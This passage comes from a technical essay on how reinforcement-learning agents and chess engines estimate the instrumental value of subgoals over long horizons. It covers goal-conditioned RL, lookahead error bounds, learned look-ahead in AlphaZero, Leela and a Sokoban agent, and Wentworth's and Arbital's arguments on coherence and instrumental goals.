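For the four-legged robot, cutting the recordings into short pieces ruined HIQL's performance but hardly affected the new method. Kang and colleagues also used their value function in HIQL's upper policy and left the rest of HIQL unchanged. Success rose from nearly zero to over 80% on two maze datasets, which agrees with Ahn and colleagues' finding that the choice of waypoint was the bottleneck.

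These results don't show that practice on near goals is enough, because the agent trains on distant goals even though no single recording shows how to reach them. TD learning can pass value from one recording to another where they overlap, and the penalty for sudden changes uses goals from anywhere in the dataset. The 11% on three cubes also suggests that a good sense of distance helps less with arranging several objects than with finding a way through a maze.

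### One distant goal and no subgoals

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) provides the most striking evidence against the need for subgoals. The agent received one distant goal and no reward, demonstrations or intermediate goals. It had to explore for itself instead of learning from a dataset. In three tasks, it had to use a simulated robot arm to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, it had to find its way through a spiral maze.

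These goals are almost impossible to reach by accident. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The trained agent first succeeded after about 3,200 attempts with the lid, 9,300 with the block, 15,900 with the peg and 11,700 in the maze, averaged over five runs.

The agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, all before it had ever reached the goal. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. It used the same learning algorithm but did worse than the original agent on all four tasks. A different algorithm, which proposes its own subgoals halfway to the final goal, rarely succeeded except in the spiral maze.

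The method does still learn values for intermediate states. It adapts CRL, the method from the scaling experiments that learns to tell states that followed an action from unrelated ones. Its critic gives a score to each combination of a state, an action and a possible future state:

$$\text{score} = \varphi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f)$$

Here φ and ψ are networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers, and the score is high if the lists match. Training uses hindsight relabelling again, so every state the agent visits serves as a goal. The "single goal" in the title is the distant one the agent pursues when it gathers experience. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on that goal, performance got worse. The experiment therefore gives the agent no subgoals to pursue, but its value function is still trained on them.

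The agent's progress before its first success, when the critic had no experience of the goal, is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues couldn't explain it, but they found that the form of the critic mattered. The agent didn't explore effectively when its critic was a single network that took the state, action and goal together.

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation by proving, under an assumption about how well training aligns the networks, that the policy acts as if it were rewarded at every state for that state's similarity to the goal. The similarity, ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), depends on the agent's current representations, not on actual distance.

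At first, nearly all states have representations similar to the goal's. As the agent explores a region without finding the goal, training lowers the similarity of the states there, and the agent moves on. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent can follow them back to it. The proof that similarity falls during exploration makes the simplifying assumption that the goal's representation stays fixed. Bastankhah and colleagues report that a version using tables shows the same pattern of exploration, so the effect doesn't depend on neural networks.

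On this account, the agent first picks up the block because it is trying states it hasn't yet ruled out, not because it has worked out that this leads to the goal. Picking up the block then makes new states available. The block's instrumental value enters the critic only after the agent succeeds. An agent can therefore complete a chain of several stages for the first time without any estimate, stored or implicit, of each stage's value.

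However, the chains were short. Each arm task had only a few stages, and the figures for random behaviour imply that episodes lasted about 125 steps with the arm and 100 in the maze. The agent could also fail thousands of times and start again, which someone with one chance at a ten-year project can't do. It received the goal at every step, and no other reward competed with it, so the experiments don't test whether an agent would keep working towards a goal it had stopped thinking about.

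They also don't test whether the agent can tell when to give up. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal and then got stuck.

A similar method, CRL, has done much worse on longer puzzles. Park and colleagues report that after learning from a billion recorded steps, it reached 62% of the goals in the giant maze but only 1% on the 20-button puzzle and none on the 24-button one. That agent couldn't explore, so the comparison isn't exact. But nobody has shown that a single goal is enough on a task of that kind.

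## Looking ahead with a world model

Dreamer and Dyna-Q use their world models for training. An agent can also use one each time it chooses an action. In this method, called lookahead, the agent simulates a plan for several steps and uses the critic only to evaluate the state where the simulation stops.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, score a plan of *H* steps like this:

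$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t} r_t + \gamma^{H}\,\hat{V}(s_H)$$

The model predicts the rewards $r_t$ and the final state $s_H$, and $\hat{V}$ is the critic's estimate. The agent takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, then replans from the new state.

An error in the critic changes the score by only γᴴ times the size of the error. With γ at 0.99 and a lookahead of H = 100 steps, γᴴ is about 0.37, so an error of 0.1 changes the score by about 0.037.

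### How much an imperfect critic can cost

Sikchi and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's loss, which is how much less total discounted reward it can expect than the best possible policy would earn. With the terms rearranged, the limit is:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^{H}\epsilon_v + \epsilon_p + 2M}{1-\gamma^{H}}$$

$$M = \epsilon_m\left(H\gamma^{H}V_{\max} + R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^{t}\right)$$

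Here $\epsilon_v$ is the critic's largest error, and $\epsilon_p$ is how far the search falls short of the best plan. *M* is the part of the bound that comes from the model's error, $\epsilon_m$, the largest share of probability the model puts on the wrong next states. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest value the critic can give. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates this bound.

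The divisor 1 − γᴴ is correct for an agent that carries out all *H* steps before replanning. For an agent that replans after every step, as Sikchi and colleagues define theirs, it makes the limit on the loss from the critic's errors too low. The limit for that agent is 2γᴴε_v/(1 − γ). This follows from an older bound for one-step lookahead, 2γε_v/(1 − γ), because searching the other *H* − 1 steps first shrinks the critic's error by a factor of γᴴ⁻¹.

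An agent that replans after every step can get stuck where an agent that carries out its whole plan would not. Suppose γ is 0.99, the reward of 1 is 300 steps away, and the agent looks 100 steps ahead. The critic's error never exceeds 0.0007, but it rates the state 99 steps ahead slightly above the state 100 steps ahead, so the plans with the highest score waste one step somewhere. If the agent wastes the first step, it is back where it started, makes the same plan again and never leaves. It loses the whole value of the first state, 0.049, although the published bound on the loss is less than 0.001. If it had carried out the whole plan, it would have wasted only one step and moved on.

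This table shows the worst-case effect of each kind of error, as a multiple of the error's size. It assumes γ is 0.99 and $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are both 1. The last column uses the published bound.

| Steps of lookahead | Critic's error, if the agent finishes each plan | Critic's error, if it replans after every step | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 19 | 181 | 1,100 |
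| 100 | 1.2 | 73 | 8,400 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 19,000 |

Longer lookahead thus makes the agent depend less on its critic and more on its model. At 100 steps, even a model error of 0.1% makes the guarantee worthless, since 8.4 is more than the agent could earn. These are worst cases, and real agents usually do much better. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the critic's errors are larger than the model's, which they expect when the agent has little data. In their robot experiments, lookahead let the agent learn from much less experience.

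### What lookahead buys on a long chain

A search that stops short of the reward depends on the critic's rating of the final state, as Dreamer's imagined trajectories do. Sikchi and colleagues treat an agent with no critic as the special case where $\hat{V}$ is 0 everywhere. On a chain where the reward is 300 steps away, this agent gives every 100-step plan a score of 0.

Lookahead helps mainly by letting the agent compare states that are far apart. Moving forward for 100 steps leads to a state with a value of 0.134, while standing still leaves the agent at 0.049. Even a rough critic can rank these two correctly, although its error could easily hide the 1% difference that a single step makes. With a critic accurate to within 10%, an agent that finishes its plans will advance at least 80 steps out of every 100. The factor of 0.37 doesn't help much, because it shrinks the correct value of the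 final state along with the error.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. With two actions per step, there are about 10³⁰ plans of 100 steps, so an agent can search only a tiny fraction of them. On a chain of several hundred steps, it will usually have to stop searching before the end and rely on a value for the state where the search stopped.

### Material and the horizon effect

Chess programs have faced this problem for decades. Only the result of a game has terminal value, but a typical position has roughly 30 legal moves (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). Five moves by each side can therefore be played in about 600 trillion ways, and most games last much longer.

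Programmers dealt with this by assigning each piece a fixed value, usually 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program searches as far as it can, then adds up the values of the pieces on each side. A rook is worth 5 only because having an extra one tends to lead to checkmate, so these values are stored instrumental estimates. They came from people rather than from the program's own world model.

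*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes how Stockfish, the strongest engine, for a long time combined search with a handcrafted evaluation of this kind and later added a neural network. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16's network learned from the estimates of an earlier version that used human rules of thumb.

Material counts miss captures that happen after the search stops, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose the search stops just after White's queen takes a defended pawn. The count shows White a pawn ahead, but Black can take the queen on the next move. A program that is bound to lose a bishop may also give up a pawn to force a reply, which pushes the capture of the bishop past the end of the search. The count then shows a loss of 1 point instead of 3. The program may do the same on its next turn, and it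 ends up losing the bishop as well as the pawns.

Search makes such errors more harmful, because the program looks for the line with the highest score, which may be one that ends where the count is most wrong. One remedy is to keep searching until the position settles. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, note that Stockfish searches deeper during a series of captures. Another remedy is to use better values for the positions where the search stops.

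### What AlphaZero learned from results

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without being given point values for the pieces. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every move and a value that estimates the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to choose which lines to explore and the values to evaluate the positions they reach.

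The value is trained to predict the result of the game that the position came from. This is the Monte Carlo method, which uses the outcome directly instead of passing it back through a chain of estimates. McGrath and colleagues' training runs contain a small exception. In 80% of games, a side resigned once its own value estimate fell to an expected score of 5% or less, so the network's estimates decided some of the results.

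To find out whether the network had learned what pieces are worth, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output from material alone:

$$v \approx \tanh\left(\sum_i w_i d_i + b\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two sides in the number of pieces of type *i*, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted the weights $w_i$ and the constant *b* on 100,000 positions and repeated this for versions of the network from different points in training. The weights moved towards the conventional piece values and came close to them after about 128,000 of the million training steps.

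A second fit used broader concepts from Stockfish. Material began to predict the network's value after about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only after 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached a similar view from samples of 100 games between successive versions. He found that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged exchanges and lost pieces, that the one from 32,000 handled material well, and that the one from 64,000 sometimes gave up material for a long-term attack.

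AlphaZero thus learned instrumental values from final results, without stored values or rewards for captures. This took a huge amount of practice. Ruoss and colleagues report 44 million games for the version they tested.

The fitted formula has almost the same form as Byrnes's sum over concepts, but it describes the network's output, not how the network computes it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation rather than cause. The network also learned more than the value of material. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, found that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than human players do. A value that depends on the whole position can reflect that a rook is trapped, which a fixed value of 5 can't do.

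The learned values also seem to deal with part of the horizon effect. McGrath and colleagues could detect from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead on its own. They also used that activity to predict Stockfish's score and studied the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 of those where the prediction favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to include the capture because its search will continue through it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next move.

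A good value estimate can even replace a search that would never end. In a fortress, the stronger side has more material but can't break through, so a program that counts pieces will rate the stronger side as winning however far it searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a fortress in which the team's network found the only drawing move and rated the position as a draw. The team chose the example, so it doesn't show how often the network evaluates fortresses correctly.

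### Playing without search

Ruoss and colleagues measured how much search still adds to good values. They ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows the same design. Each played in three forms, and the ratings were:

| Program | Move probabilities only | Values only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
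| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Compared with using values alone, search raised AlphaZero's rating by about 480 points and Leela's by about 440. By the standard rating formula, the version with search would score over 90% against the version without it.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to play without search. It learned from 10 million human games, in which Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning after every legal move. These 15 billion estimates took about 8,864 days of Stockfish computation. The network, which has 270 million weights, played by choosing the move with the highest predicted value.

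The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Almost none of the starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have just remembered the answers. It reached a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

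This is strong evidence that a value function can guide an agent through a series of moves without explicit lookahead. But the network learned from values that a search had already computed, so this isn't evidence that an agent could learn such good values from game results alone. The network also played worse than Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger one would close the gap.

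The network had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to a 100% chance of winning. A checkmate in three moves and one in five therefore had the same value. Other strong moves also fell into the top category, because training divided the scale from 0 to 100% into only 128 categories.

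When several moves looked equally good, the agent chose among them somewhat at random. It could start towards one win and switch to another on the next move, since it had no record of its earlier choices. Sometimes it drew or lost, because every extra move gave it another chance to make a mistake.

This is the same tie as in the savings example when γ is 1. The agent could fail to win even if every value in the won positions were correct. A target that was slightly lower for each additional move needed to reach checkmate would have given the moves different values, but the network would then have had to learn those small differences accurately.

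Ruoss and colleagues instead used search to finish won games. If the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation matched, the agent played Stockfish's move. They introduced this for games against people and programs on Lichess, so the agent's ratings there partly reflect Stockfish's help.

Networks that play without search have improved since then. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100. But the best engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 computer ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which both combine search with learned values.

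### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A network without a search program around it may still look ahead internally. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, an agent for such tasks. It is a network with a memory that it updates several times before each move, and it has no explicit world model or planner. It did about as well as agents designed to plan, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving. This looked like planning, but learned rules of thumb might have produced the same results.

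Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict two things about each square of the 8 × 8 board. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square again, and from which direction. The second was whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The probes' input was the part of the agent's memory that corresponds to that square.

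The best single-square probes for the direction of box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means no missed pushes and no false ones, compared with about 0.4 for probes that read a 3 × 3 patch of the board itself. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, often within the agent's first few moves.

Bush and colleagues also watched the routes develop. The agent extended several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, it began with a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

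To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes. The agent normally takes the short one. They then altered its memory to mark the squares on the short path as ones it would never step on and the first square of the long path as part of its route. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they altered. Random changes of similar size worked about 30% of the time. Rerouting a box was harder, succeeding 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 31% for random changes.

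The agent's plans cover the rest of the puzzle rather than a fixed number of moves. The recorded episodes averaged roughly 25 to 35 steps, so the evidence extends about that far ahead. The agent seems to keep a map of where things will go. Bush and colleagues rejected the idea that it stores a timed list of its next actions.

The agent adapted when a new wall blocked its route, but it sometimes kept to its old route when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter one. Dyna-Q similarly missed a new shortcut. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat a complete route as finished and stop searching.

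These results make the distinction between a value function and a world model less sharp. The agent learned to predict the effects of its actions from training on reward alone, although its designers gave it no separate part for this. However, the probes tested for routes, not for the value the agent assigned to each push. The agent may not need those values while the whole route is in its memory. Bush and colleagues found early signs of similar planning in one other game, but say it is still unknown whether agents generally learn to plan.

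### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found something similar in Leela's network when it plays without search (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They selected puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) summarises their main tests. In one, they replaced the network's internal activity at a single square and measured how much the odds of the correct move changed. The effect was unusually large for squares that would matter only later, when a move in the best line ends there. In another, they removed a single connection that carries information between squares, and this also reduced the odds of the correct move unusually sharply. The network was therefore using information about future moves.

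Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) extended the tests in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions.

The network can find a good line and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the correct move and then loses it. It concludes that learned preferences for certain kinds of move can override normally working look-ahead. Byrnes expects the human brain to combine imagined outcomes with cached values, so a strong cached value could presumably override the imagined outcomes in the same way.

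Seven moves is short compared with a whole game, so Leela's network also has to evaluate the position where its internal look-ahead stops. When Leela also runs its usual search, the network looks further ahead from the end of each line the search explores. From the opening, neither the search nor the network's look-ahead usually reaches checkmate.

### What competence at many goals implies

*General agents contain world models (2025)* argues that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model, whatever its design. It proves that the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment.

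The theorem has three main assumptions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent takes a goal as an input, like the goal-conditioned agents in the previous section. And the agent performs within a fixed margin of the best possible on every goal in a broad class, up to a certain depth. A goal's depth is roughly the number of stages the agent has to complete in sequence.

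An agent's choices can reveal its model of the world. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door with some probability *p*. Before ten presses, the agent must go left or right. Going left succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and going right succeeds if it opens more than *k* times. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely to succeed. If *p* is 0.7, it goes right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7. By varying *k* and watching where the agent switches, we can work out that *p* is about 0.7, even if nothing inside the agent is labelled with that number.

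We could estimate *p* more precisely from the choices with a hundred presses than with one, which would show only whether *p* is above or below a half. Similarly, the theorem implies that an agent that succeeds more often, or at deeper goals, must have a more accurate model. It guarantees nothing useful if the agent's goals have only one stage.

An agent that can complete many different long chains of subgoals must have information about what its actions lead to, and it would need the same information to work out the instrumental value of a new subgoal. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a single goal, such as winning at chess, because that agent could learn which moves work without learning what every other move would do.

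The theorem concerns what an observer could work out from the agent's choices, so it also doesn't show that the agent looks ahead when it acts. An agent could make the same choices by simulating the future or by taking them directly from a goal-conditioned value function. Either method would have to be accurate about every stage of the chain.

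## Computing instrumental value by expected-utility reasoning

An agent that knows what its actions lead to can calculate how useful a subgoal is, even if it has never reached that subgoal. Expected-utility theory describes how to do this, and Skade's proposal to store a number with each subgoal relies on this kind of calculation.

### Utility belongs to outcomes

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky builds a decision-maker from a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action *A* is

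$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} P(O \mid A)\,U(O)$$

His example is the sister who needs penicillin. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. If she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, giving it to her has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3.

Penicillin has no utility of its own here, since the 0.9 comes entirely from the decision-maker's beliefs about it. If she came to believe that penicillin would cut her chance of living to 10%, the figure would immediately drop to 0.1 without any utility changing.

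Yudkowsky uses expected-utility reasoning to answer the common objection that an agent caring only about leaving descendants would starve unless it also valued food for its own sake. He replies that the agent would eat because it would leave no more descendants if it died, just as people open car doors without valuing open doors for their own sake. This reply works only if the agent already knows it needs food. An agent that could learn this only by starving would need some other reason to eat.

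### The cost of starting from scratch

Yudkowsky's formula treats a whole plan as a single action, so the number of actions to compare grows exponentially with the length of the plan. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) shows the problem, and the usual solution, with a small game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player picks one of four operations:

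- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number outside the range does nothing. Only the final number earns points, so earlier numbers are valuable only for what they lead to.

There are 4¹⁰ sequences of ten operations, or about a million. But many of them pass through the same numbers, and the best way to continue from 23 with five turns left doesn't depend on how the player got there. So a program can work out the best achievable score for each number at each turn and store it in a cache. The cache has 1,000 entries, and the program compares four options to fill each one. With 20 turns, the cache needs only 2,000 entries, even though there are about a trillion sequences.

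The entries are stored instrumental values. The program computes them from the final scores and the rules, without playing any practice games. It can then choose its move on any turn by looking up four numbers.

### Checking stored values against their neighbours

Cached values can be wrong, but each must agree with the values of the states that come next. If *U* gives the points for each final state and *T* is the last time step, the condition is

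$$V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s',t+1), \qquad V(s,T) = U(s)$$

where *s′* ranges over the states the player can reach in one turn. This is a form of the Bellman equation, which TD learning also tries to satisfy. Wentworth calls a cache coherent if all its entries pass this test. If they do, and the final entries match the points, every entry is correct.

Suppose a player's score is the number they finish on. A player on 24 with two turns left should subtract 1 to get 23, then triple it and add 1 to finish on 70. If an error changes the stored value of 12 with one turn left from 14 to 150, the player instead halves 24 to reach 12 and finishes on 14. Checking five entries would reveal the error, because 12 can only be followed by 12, 14, 11 or 6, and none of these has a value of 150.

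Wentworth thinks human values go wrong in a similar way. People can pick up an instrumental value just by hearing that something is good, and some ideas spread because they include the claim that spreading them is important. Someone who absorbs this claim will spread the idea whether or not it serves anything else they care about.

The test can't find an error in the final scores. If the table of points wrongly gave 14 a score of 150, a program could still compute a coherent cache from it. The test also can't find errors if payoffs can arrive on every turn. A payoff of 136 for leaving 12 would make 12's value of 150 correct, and similar payoffs could justify any set of values. So the test is informative only over a stretch with no payoffs, such as the middle of a subgoal chain.

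The same reasoning applies to behaviour, even if we can't see the agent's values. Suppose an agent saves whenever it has nothing and wastes the money whenever it has savings, although it could stay as it is in either case. If only its final state matters, the first choice implies that having savings is at least as good as having nothing, and the second implies the reverse, so the agent can't be pursuing either state as a distant goal. But if it earns a bonus every time it finishes saving, as in the earlier example of subgoal reward, the same behaviour can maximise its reward.

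Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove a general version in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. If a policy's choices contradict each other in a way that links all the final states together, the policy is optimal only if every final state is equally good. For example, a policy that never moves, although it could reach any state, treats whichever state it starts in as the best, so it can't be pursuing any particular one.

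The theorem assumes that actions have deterministic results and that the agent can observe the whole state. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails without full observation, because it no longer makes sense to assign values to the earlier states. They also describe an approximate version, in which a contradiction limits how much two final states can differ in value. This limit is much weaker on a long chain, because small local errors can add up. In the combination-lock experiment, two critics had similar TD errors, but one had much less accurate values.

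### Environments where every policy passes

Discussion under a related post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), produced the objection that in some environments every policy passes this test. Suppose each choice leads to a new state and no two routes meet, so the possible histories form a tree. We can then take any policy and give each ending a utility of minus the number of times the agent must depart from the policy to reach it. Following the policy is then the best choice from every state, even if the policy looks aimless.

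A language model writing text is in this position if the state is everything written so far, because it adds one piece of text at a time and only one sequence of additions leads to any given text. The agent that keeps saving and wasting its money would also be in this position if the state included its full bank statements, because having savings for the first time would then be a different state from having them for the tenth time.

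Storing values is also less useful in a tree. The cache in Wentworth's game saves work because many routes lead to the same number. In a tree, only one route leads to each state, so the first calculation has to visit every state even with a cache. Both the saving and the test depend on describing states without including how the agent reached them.

For a subgoal chain, it usually seems reasonable to leave some details out of the description of an outcome. If all that matters is whether the person gets the job, it makes no difference whether they bought the car in March or April. But someone who claims that an agent fails the test must first say which details of the outcome count.

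*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* treats coherence as a matter of degree. It measures how much more likely a given policy is to result from choosing a reward function at random and then an optimal policy for it than from choosing a policy at random. Simpler reward functions, which assign rewards to fewer moves, get more weight. In small artificial environments, the best single predictor of coherence was how often the policy stayed in one state for good. This measure does not rate every policy as fully coherent, but its result depends on which reward functions count as simple.

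### Whether an agent has to value the means for their own sake

The Orthogonality Thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some people have argued against it on the grounds that an agent that values resources only as a means to something else will be worse at getting them than an agent that values them terminally. If only agents that value resources terminally become good at acquiring them, the most capable agents will all have that goal.

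Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies with the example of an agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. To make them, it needs to control matter, which requires exploring space, which requires building probes. Many levels further down, it has to lay rails for a cart of titanium and, below that, move a lever. At every level, it must avoid methods that would ruin a goal higher up.

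Like a paperclip maker, an agent that only wants to hoard matter needs probes, rails and levers, and has to keep the steps involved from interfering with each other. The paperclip maker must also check that it can still turn the matter into paperclips. Most of the thinking goes into working out how to build probes at all, so one extra link at the top of a chain of 25 should take little more thought.

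Arbital supports this with an example from chess. A program plays better when it evaluates every move by its effect on the chance of winning than when one part defends the queen and another seizes the centre, each regardless of the consequences. Chess programs did rely on fixed piece values for decades, but they added them into a single score and used search to look for exceptions.

The argument assumes that the agent has enough computing power to check distant consequences whenever a choice might have large ones. It also assumes that most choices don't need this check, so the agent can lay a length of track without thinking about paperclips. Arbital also considers a final goal that makes every check take 5% more computation. It argues that an agent with this goal should do the extra computation, because a helper that needed less but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless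 to it.

This is a good argument about planning, but it doesn't show that the two goals are equally hard to learn. A hoarder that learns from reward gets a reward for every tonne of matter it acquires. The paperclip maker might get no reward until it makes its first paperclip, so a critic trained on its experience would have all the problems of a long horizon. The two agents are nearly equal only if they already have a world model good enough to connect matter with paperclips.

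### What a single figure leaves out

An instrumental goal comes with restrictions that a number doesn't express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, give the example of someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa powder. The baker doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done, but a melted oven or broken eggs during the trip to buy cocoa would defeat the purpose of the trip. A note reading "get cocoa, expected usefulness 9" omits these restrictions, so an agent that relied only on the note might break the eggs while getting the cocoa.

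The agent could check each action against the whole plan, but this requires much more computation when it pursues several subgoals at once. Ten subgoals with five possible methods each give almost ten million combinations. A commenter on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* suggests that a powerful AI could set internal prices for things like iron ore and robot-hours. It would repeatedly look for local changes that saved it "money" and adjust the prices as it went. A method that used up a scarce resource would then be expensive whichever subgoal it served.

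These prices are stored instrumental estimates with a rule for revising them. They work only for side effects that the agent can identify and price. Another commenter points out that damage to the agent's reputation might be too hard to price because people respond in complicated ways, and that the agent may do better to avoid such damage by default and consider exceptions one at a time.

Stored figures also go wrong if the agent adds them up. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* notes that a sum of instrumental values may count the same value more than once. In the savings example, having savings is worth 9 and owning the car is worth 10, but a plan that includes both earns only one reward of 10. An agent that scored the plan at 19 would prefer plans with more milestones. Byrnes's weighted sum could double-count in the same way if "savings" and "car" were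 both active in a thought, each with its full value. Training would have to lower the weights to compensate.

### Cached or amortized

Wentworth counts both a table and a trained network as ways of storing instrumental values. Some people think "cached" is a misleading word for the network, because it suggests a record that the agent looks up. They prefer "amortized", because training does the heavy computation in advance and the agent benefits every time it runs the network.

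The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search is a clear case of computing values rather than looking them up, since it could rate positions it hadn't seen in training. But Wentworth uses "cache" to mean a store of results that would take a lot of computation to reproduce, and the network's weights serve that purpose. The two sides mostly agree about what the network does, and disagree about whether it is less misleading to compare it to a calculation or to a cache.

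Still, the difference between a table and a network matters when a value is missing or wrong. If a table has no entry for a state, the agent can tell that it needs to calculate one. A network returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training, and the agent can't tell from the number alone that it is a guess. Overwriting a table entry changes only that entry, but training a network on one corrected value also changes its ratings of similar states, which can make those ratings more or less accurate.

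Neither kind of storage necessarily keeps the reasons for a value. Yudkowsky suspects that people don't keep a full history of where their values came from either. Suppose someone is saving for a car and taking driving lessons, both to get a job. If they learn that the job no longer exists, they may stop saving but keep going to the lessons, because nothing reminds them that the lessons were for the job too.

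Skade's proposal combines the two arrangements. A subgoal's instrumental value is stored as a record, which the world model can change in one step. The critic's tendency to act on these values is amortized, since it is learned in training and changes slowly.

### A chain of twenty subgoals

Explicit calculation has its own weakness, because small errors in the probabilities multiply over a long chain. Suppose a project has 20 subgoals, each must succeed for the next to be possible, and success at the end is worth 100. If each subgoal has an independent 95% chance of success, the project's expected value is 100 × 0.95²⁰, or about 36. At 90% each, it is about 12. An error of five percentage points per step therefore changes the project's estimated value by a factor of about three.

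The error can also reverse a decision. Suppose the alternative is a project with ten subgoals and a payoff of 50. At 95% per step, the long project is worth 36 and the short one 30. At 90%, the long project is worth 12 and the short one 17, so the agent should choose the short one.

This depends on the errors all going in the same direction. If the estimates are too high for some steps and too low for others, with a typical error of about 5% of the estimate, most of the errors cancel and the total will usually be wrong by less than a third. But an agent that searches for the plan with the highest value will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated, so the errors in that plan will cancel less than those in a plan chosen at random.

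It also depends on failure being final. If the agent can try each failed subgoal once more, with the same chance as before, a success rate of 95% per attempt becomes 99.75% per subgoal, and 90% becomes 99%. The whole project then succeeds 95% or 82% of the time, respectively. For a chain of several hundred steps, being able to recover from failures may matter more than estimating their probability precisely.

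### When an explicit estimate beats a learned one

The difference between a 95% and a 90% success rate per step is hard to measure. After 100 attempts at similar steps, an agent's estimate would still typically be off by two or three percentage points. But an agent that had attempted the whole project 20 times would expect about seven successes if the per-step rate were 95%, and two or three if it were 90%. It could learn the project's value fairly well from these results without dividing the project into steps.

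The learned estimate would also reflect anything the agent left out of its calculation. If the project has a 21st subgoal that nobody listed, with a 50% chance of success, the calculated figure is twice as high as it should be. The record of completed attempts already includes the effect of the missing subgoal.

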